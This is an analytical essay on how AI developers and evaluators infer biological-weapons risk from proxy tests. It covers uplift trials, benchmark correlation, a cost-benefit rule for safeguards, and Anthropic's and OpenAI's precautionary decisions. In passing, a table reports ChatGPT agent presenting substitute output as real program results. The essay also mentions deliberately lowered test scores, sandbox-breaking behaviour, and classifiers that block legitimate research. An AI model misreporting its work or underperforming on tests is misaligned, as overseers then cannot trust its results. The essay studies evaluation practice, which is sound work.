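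A proposed test, harder than Active Site's trial, would give non-experts three months and $50,000 to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, with a large payment for success. Half would have an AI model and half only the internet. Unlike Active Site's participants, they would have to find a procedure and buy their own equipment. If many of the people with models succeeded and hardly anyone else did, it would be difficult to dismiss the result as skill at answering questions. If both groups did well, the result would be alarming because it would show that non-experts can make a virus without AI, and restricting AI models would do little about that.

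People might still disagree about who counts as a non-expert in such a trial, or whether a 5% success rate is enough to justify expensive precautions. It would help to settle these questions before the results come in. Otherwise, developers and sceptics can respond to every pass by asking for a harder test, and a dangerous model might pass every existing test before anyone agrees on what would count as proof.

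Harder written tests can also lose their value quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's annual review of AI that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". It also reports that Irregular released a more realistic cyber benchmark in late June and that other companies have been building similar ones.

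Difficulty alone is not enough, because it can be unrelated to danger. Evaluators could make an electronics quiz harder by asking about the history of valve manufacture. A harmless model with a wide education would eventually pass, but that would be no evidence that it could build a receiver. The added difficulty has to come from skills a builder needs, such as finding a fault without a list of possible causes. In biology and cybersecurity, testing such skills makes the test more sensitive and harder to publish.

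### Checking whether a proxy predicts anything

Evaluators usually rely on expert judgement to decide whether a proxy resembles the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking the resemblance with data. In their example scheme, experts rate every task on 18 features, such as the expertise it requires, how much chemistry or programming it involves, and how easily someone could detect it. A formula turns the ratings into a similarity score for any two tasks. Researchers then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other.

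They suggest that a proxy should reach an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 on similar tasks before anyone extends its results to less similar ones. R² compares the errors of a prediction with the errors from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

"Out-of-sample" means that researchers test the prediction on cases they did not use to develop it. Suppose they use beginners' gains on an amplifier task to predict their gains on doorbells, intercoms and other harmless projects. If guessing the average gives a typical error of 20 percentage points, predictions with an R² of 0.25 have a typical error of about 17. So a proxy can meet the standard and still predict poorly. Such a result would be better than no evidence that the proxy predicts anything, but too weak to support a confident claim that a model is safe.

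The appendix recommends a much lower threshold, a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target task. At the minimum, a straight-line prediction has an R² of only about 0.06, which would reduce the typical error from 20 points to a little over 19.

In the appendix's worked example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire sensitive biological materials. The two tasks have a similarity score of 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy would meet the correlation standard. The numbers in this calculation are only illustrative. With the other numbers unchanged, two tasks with a similarity score of zero would still have a 68% chance of meeting the standard, so researchers would need real data before using the formula.

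The main obstacle is that the method requires measuring uplift on the target task, which nobody can do for a weapon. Researchers can show that an amplifier task predicts success with doorbells and intercoms, but they still have to assume that the pattern extends to the forbidden receiver. This assumption is more reasonable if the proxy has predicted well across many varied tasks. Testing that would take a lot of work, since each pair requires two uplift measurements. Short computer-based tasks would be an easier place to start.

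### Ten tests are not ten independent results

Developers often report a long list of scores, but counting each one as separate evidence assumes that the results are independent. In the example, the odds that the model was dangerous were 1 to 9 before the original test, and a pass multiplies the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.63. If the results were independent, ten passes on tests with the same pass rates would multiply the odds by about 135 and raise the probability of danger from 10% to 94%.

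Suppose the same 60% of harmless models pass all ten tests because they are good at science in general, while the other 40% fail all ten. Dangerous models that pass one test also pass the rest. Once a model has passed the first test, the other nine provide no further evidence, and the probability that it is dangerous stays at 15%.

Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes, but probably nearer the second. Ren and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between general capability and each part of WMDP. A standard formula gives a rough idea of what such overlap does:

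equivalent number of independent tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of tests and r is the average correlation between them. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The formula strictly concerns the precision of an average, not the probability of danger, but correlation between tests also reduces how much evidence of danger they provide together.

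Low scores on several tests are weaker evidence of safety when the failures share a cause. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of failing each of ten tests, for unrelated reasons, it would fail all ten about once in ten million attempts. But if the failures have a single cause, such as an evaluator who gives the model no tools, it could fail all ten 20% of the time. The reviewers of DeepMind's case raised this concern when they found that its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.

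Evaluators learn more from a new test if it has different weaknesses from the last one. After a model passes a virology quiz, a second quiz mostly measures the same knowledge again. An agent task would also show whether the model can carry out a plan, and a human trial would show whether a beginner can use its advice. If all three kinds of test agreed, it would be harder to attribute the results to a clue in the wording or to general knowledge.

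### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

Because proxy tests have limitations, some critics have asked for laboratory trials instead. SecureBio replies that tests are useful as one of several tiers of evidence. Theoretical arguments are the lowest tier, followed by evaluations of models, which range from simple quizzes to long agent tasks. Uplift trials with real laboratory work rank above these, and actual incidents and near misses rank highest.

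Arguments are easy to make, and they persuaded many people to start studying the problem. But a sceptic can reject an argument that weapons knowledge will follow from other kinds of knowledge, whereas a test can at least show what knowledge each model has. SecureBio compares tests with the laboratory experiments that drug companies run on cells before giving a drug to patients. Both are cheap enough to repeat often, unlike trials with people. SecureBio writes such tests and has an interest in defending them, but this point about cost is hard to dispute. A saturated test is still uninformative, even if it is cheap to run.

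SecureBio also values tests for ruling out hazardous capability, provided that evaluators have tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, it considers wrongly clearing a dangerous model far worse than wrongly suspecting a harmless one. With the invented numbers, about one in 180 models that fail the original test is still dangerous. If missing a dangerous model would do more than 180 times as much damage as adding unnecessary safeguards, and the safeguards work, a developer should add them even when a model fails the test.

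Some of the weaknesses that SecureBio acknowledges make a low score less reliable over time as evidence that a model lacks hazardous capability. Once a test affects decisions, a developer has a reason to lower the model's score without reducing its underlying ability. A model's usefulness can also jump while its scores rise smoothly. For example, AI coding agents suddenly became popular once they were good enough for many real programming jobs, and nobody knows where a similar threshold might lie in biology.

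Even the top tier may not settle the question, because if someone carried out an attack after using an AI model, investigators would still have to ask whether the attack would have happened without the model. SecureBio expects the first such attackers to be people who were already close to being able to carry out an attack, which would make the model's contribution particularly hard to prove.

SecureBio's most practical suggestion is to use the results of uplift trials, which are rare, to improve the benchmarks that are run more often. Researchers would use a trial's records to find where a model helped or misled people, then look for benchmark tasks that reveal the same strengths and errors. SecureBio calls these measures "correlates of uplift", after "correlates of protection", the blood measurements that doctors use to estimate how well a vaccine protects someone. For example, evaluators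 could use similar harmless tasks to check whether a new model still makes the sequence errors that models made in Active Site's cloning task. If it no longer made them, evaluators would have a specific reason to expect more uplift than the trial found.

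## How developers and evaluators decide on proxy evidence

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows for certain whether it is dangerous. If they wait for proof before adding safeguards, people could misuse the model in the meantime. Developers therefore often add safeguards against a danger that nobody has shown to exist, and this can be reasonable.

### A rule for acting without proof

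One simple rule is to add safeguards when

P × L > C

P is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the average loss that the safeguards would avert if it is, and C is the loss that the safeguards cause, including harm to people with good reasons to ask the questions they block.

Suppose a model might be able to help beginners build the forbidden radio. If it can, safeguards would prevent an average of $5 billion of damage. Running them costs $10 million. They also block many harmless questions, so 45,000 electronics researchers each lose 40 hours of work, worth $90 million in total at $50 an hour. The safeguards therefore cost $100 million and are worth adding if P, the probability that the model can help beginners build the radio, is above 2% ($100 million ÷ $5 billion).

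The table applies this rule to two of the invented electronics tests from the previous section, where the chance of danger starts at 10%.

| What the developer knows | Chance of danger | Expected loss averted | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 10% | $500 million | Yes |
| Model passed the original test | 15% | $768 million | Yes |
| Model failed the original test | 0.6% | $28 million | No |
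| Model passed the "too easy" test | 10.3% | $514 million | Yes |
| Model failed the "too easy" test | 4.3% | $213 million | Yes |

A pass on the original test makes the developer more worried but doesn't change the decision, because the safeguards were already justified. Only a failure would change it. The easy test can't change the decision, so running it doesn't help the developer decide.

The cost to researchers affects the result as much as the danger does. If the developer could block 85% fewer harmless questions without weakening the protection, the total cost would fall to $23.5 million and the break-even probability to about 0.5%. Safeguards would then be narrowly worth adding, even for the model that failed the original test.

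The weakness of the rule is that P and L are usually guesses. Someone who puts the loss at $500 billion can justify these safeguards at a probability of 0.02%, and could defend almost any restriction in the same way. The calculation should also include unlikely but very large losses caused by the safeguards, since a blocked question might have led to a vaccine. The rule counts everyone's losses, but a developer that counted only its own would probably add too few safeguards, because the public would suffer most of the damage from an attack while the developer loses the customers who get tired of refusals.

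### Claude Opus 4 and a risk that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching protections to capabilities, requires the company to strengthen its protections if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. In 2025, the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

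In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections. According to a summary of the Opus 4 *System card*, the tests behind the decision to add them included acquisition-planning trials, expert red-teaming, virology questions and LAB-Bench. After these tests, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. Ho and Berg quote its reason for adding them anyway, which was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

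Anthropic also wanted practice with its ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model had not needed them, but that it started preparing because it expected a later model might. The protections include classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights. The classifiers are meant to block extended help through the whole process of making a weapon, not single facts that anyone could look up.

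Anthropic admitted that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The decision is easier to defend on weak evidence because the company could reverse it.

### ChatGPT agent and the argument from small steps

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code. Under its rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but would treat it as High as a precaution. The table shows some of the results OpenAI had.

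| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images, 350 questions | No higher than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| Finding errors in protocols, 108 open-ended questions | Highest of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple-choice | Above 63%, the score of an 80th-percentile expert | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
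| Questions needing a thorough literature search | 4 of 10 right | OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5 |
| Using a protein-design program | Failed, then passed off substitute output as real | o3 had made the same kind of error |

Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. But they found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts estimated uplift from their own use of the model, since none of these tests compared novices with and without it.

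OpenAI based its decision on cumulative progress rather than any single result. It argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over the threshold. Considering cumulative progress matters because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one may never see a change large enough to act on, even if ten small changes add up to a big one.

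OpenAI could have made the same argument one model earlier or later, though, so it doesn't establish which model crossed the threshold. It is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI repeated the decision in nearly the same words for the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next major model. That was consistent, since a more capable successor is unlikely to be safer to release without protection. But a precautionary label can then pass from model to model without anyone ever having shown that the danger exists.

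### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's 2026 documents use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches *CB-2* if it can replace the rare, world-leading experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons of this kind. In the radio example, CB-1 would mean helping a hobbyist build a receiver from published plans, and CB-2 would mean replacing the engineer a company needs to invent a new kind of receiver.

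Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. Both products are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos is for vetted partners.

For CB-1, Anthropic reports three automated tests. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 56%, far above the experts' 22%. On a test of getting past the checks on DNA orders, it produced workable designs for only 2 of 10 targets, below Anthropic's threshold for even low concern. The results were mixed, but as with the easy electronics test, no likely score would have changed Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier, weaker models, so it would have treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without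 compelling evidence to the contrary".

The decision on CB-2 was harder. Anthropic considers its strongest evidence for CB-2 to be an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the general microbiologists' teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

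Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams is a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference, general teams would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's reading but doesn't rule out a moderate specialist advantage. Every team had the model, so the exercise also can't show whether specialists would have done better without it. The 72.5 days figure is an estimate, since nobody did the work unaided.

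Two other findings pointed towards CB-2. First, Mythos 5 was the best model at predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus shell, of a kind used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. It stayed accurate when the researchers gave it training data that had misled other models. Contamination is unlikely because the sequences were unpublished. Second, several of the experts who questioned the model said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

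Anthropic cites the model's weak original thinking and poor judgement as evidence against CB-2 capability. The model combined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic also could not check whether the model's biological designs would work in practice, so the evidence on both sides is incomplete.

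### Large uplift below the threshold

In the same document, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. This is compatible with its verdict on CB-2, because that threshold concerns replacing experts, not just helping them. For example, a model might let a team of radio engineers finish a new design in two months instead of a year. If the team still needs its chief designer to spot mistakes, the model has provided a large uplift without replacing that expert.

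The distinction is coherent, but it shows that a threshold can be a poor guide to harm. A team that already has its specialists might become much more dangerous with a model that falls short of CB-2. Anthropic evidently recognised this, because it added safeguards without declaring the threshold crossed. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology, and planned a separate programme to give vetted researchers access to the full capabilities. It judged the catastrophic risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

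These safeguards may be least effective against the attackers the model would help most. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights, though it did not think such states were making this a priority. In the decision rule, the loss averted by classifiers on the public product therefore includes little of the harm such a state could do.

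Anthropic's later verdicts have been similar. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among its policy changes, so "not crossed" may not mean exactly the same thing in every document. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, provides limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

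In the most recent decision, in November 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from another 16-hour exercise, which included a task to design work on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders thought the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Of the 16 participants on that task, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

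Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what score would have changed it, which seems fair. OpenAI used the argument from small steps to justify acting early. Without a stated limit, though, small steps can also lead a developer to delay action indefinitely, because each new model looks only slightly more capable than one it has already cleared.

### What the safeguards cost researchers

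Anthropic says it prioritized robustness and coverage in Fable 5's classifiers so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise later. When they block a question in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz described the range of biology questions that triggered this as sometimes "comically" broad.

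Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% by August, though virology and toxicology remained off limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If nothing else changed between the two reductions, about 9% of the original blocks would remain (0.15 × 0.6). Yet Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, which significantly limits its use for many working biologists.

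A researcher loses less by getting an answer from an older model than by getting a refusal, particularly if the question was easy. Researchers can also apply for fuller access through Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists, which requires paperwork but unblocks some questions. These measures lower C in the decision rule. Whether they also lower L depends on how much protection the classifiers have lost. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, but that is the company's own assessment.

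### Is precaution enough?

Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' evaluations of biological risk in June 2025, shortly after the decision on Opus 4. They found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections. These conclusions are consistent because the tests were also too limited to establish safety, and the results made the danger plausible.

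Much of Ho and Berg's criticism concerned secrecy. Fixed question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For most other tests, the companies published so little that outsiders had to take the results on trust. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk, though xAI has since begun to publish this. Ho and Berg doubt that keeping information from attackers fully explains the secrecy, since the companies also left out harmless details such as the range of a marking scale. Developers may also have a reason to test too lightly, because a worrying result creates extra work. Ho and Berg suggest that outside evaluators might deserve more trust.

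*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, argues that governments need more evidence before they act. They examined four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The study with the most alarming conclusion had no comparison group that used only the internet, and the other three did not establish a statistically significant uplift. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in all three of those. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to analyse every step of an attack, from intention to release, and to pay more attention to AI systems built specifically for biology. They want policy to promote precise threat models and sound experiments rather than require tests whose meaning is unclear. They also say that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

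Supporters of precaution can reply that sound experiments take too long, as Active Site's trial did. Ho and Berg suspect that regular physical tests may be too much to ask of developers. Since Peppin and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's planning trials have also found clear gains over using the internet alone.

Peppin and colleagues' position still counts against the decision rule. The rule multiplies a guessed probability by a guessed loss, so the result is also a guess, and nobody can estimate the loss a safeguard would avert without a threat model that shows which step the safeguard blocks. If the radio-builder's main obstacle is getting a coil, checking who buys coils may prevent more radios than blocking questions about circuits, and inconvenience fewer people.

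Under the rule, a developer can also act now and still pay for better studies. In the radio example, a perfect study would let the developer drop the safeguards in the 90% of cases where the model is harmless, saving $90 million on average. Even the original electronics test is worth about $26 million. Dropping safeguards for the 36.2% of models that fail it saves $36 million on average, but one model in 500 is dangerous and fails, which leads to an average loss of $10 million. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so an experiment at that price would be worth running if it had even a modest chance of changing such a decision.

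How long a precaution should last without better evidence remains in dispute. Anthropic said it might remove the protections from Opus 4, but a developer could also state in advance which results would lead it to do so. Critics would then know what evidence to collect, and the developer would find that evidence harder to ignore.

### What a careful report should state

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has gathered evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to make their results easier to compare. Its August 2026 plan, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, covers tests of models and safeguards and studies of human uplift, and states that "none of these evaluations directly measure biological risk". To infer risk from a result, evaluators also need a threat model and evidence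 that the measured ability would remove an obstacle or make the harm worse.

A report on a proxy test should therefore give at least the following.

- *The threat model.* It should name the attacker, the route to harm and the obstacle that the tested ability would remove.
- *The user.* OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices, while CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams. A result that is reassuring about one may be worthless for the other.
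- *The baseline.* "Better than humans" is too vague. SecureBio supplied virology troubleshooting questions for two tests on which the human averages were 40% and 22%.
- *The elicitation.* The report should say whether safeguards were on, which tools the model had and how many attempts it made. NTI points out that merely changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can alter its score, and that evaluators don't always report the setting.
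- *The conclusion the test can bear.* A low score helps rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to it and the elicitation was adequate. Good results on a safeguard test apply only to the set-up tested, and those of an uplift study only to similar people and tasks, unless the report gives evidence that they extend further.

For the forbidden radio, such a report could be quite short:

> We are concerned about beginners building a receiver from published plans. We turned off the model's safeguards and gave it a calculator and ten attempts per question. It answered 92% of our electronics questions correctly, while hobbyists with the internet answered 70%. We therefore can't rule out that the model would help a beginner, but we haven't shown that it would, because no beginner used it and nobody built a receiver.

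NTI's group also plans to give its members the same finding and ask what each would decide about safeguards and release. Their answers should show whether they disagree about the evidence, the threat or the amount of risk to accept. But the group will discuss only public information, so it can't make up for what developers keep private.

### "Could not rule out" and "has been shown to"

Press reports often present a precaution as a finding. The word "could" makes this easy because it can mean either that a model has an ability or that nobody has ruled it out.

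Some coverage of ChatGPT agent overstated the evidence of risk. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) has the weaker "might raise" in its first sentence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reports that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts in carrying out harmful actions". OpenAI had said that it was acting without definitive evidence, and had claimed no such finding.

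Fortune (2025) includes the missing half, quoting an OpenAI staff member who said "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice, but thought releasing it without protections would have been deeply irresponsible. NTI's *Risky Business* is also close to the original, explaining that OpenAI believes there is a risk and is taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI's own label adds to the confusion, because "High capability" sounds like a measurement. "Treated as High" would be clearer, since it describes a decision.

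Reports of misuse can be misread in the same way. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The wording leaves open whether the scientists intended to make a weapon and whether the model gave them help they couldn't have got elsewhere, but a reader could easily take it as proof of both.

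Blurring can also make a model sound safer than its developer believes. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the June release, says Anthropic believes Mythos 5 "cannot substitute for human expertise" in developing chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had judged only that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, and said this judgement was much less clear than for its earlier models. It also wrote that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.
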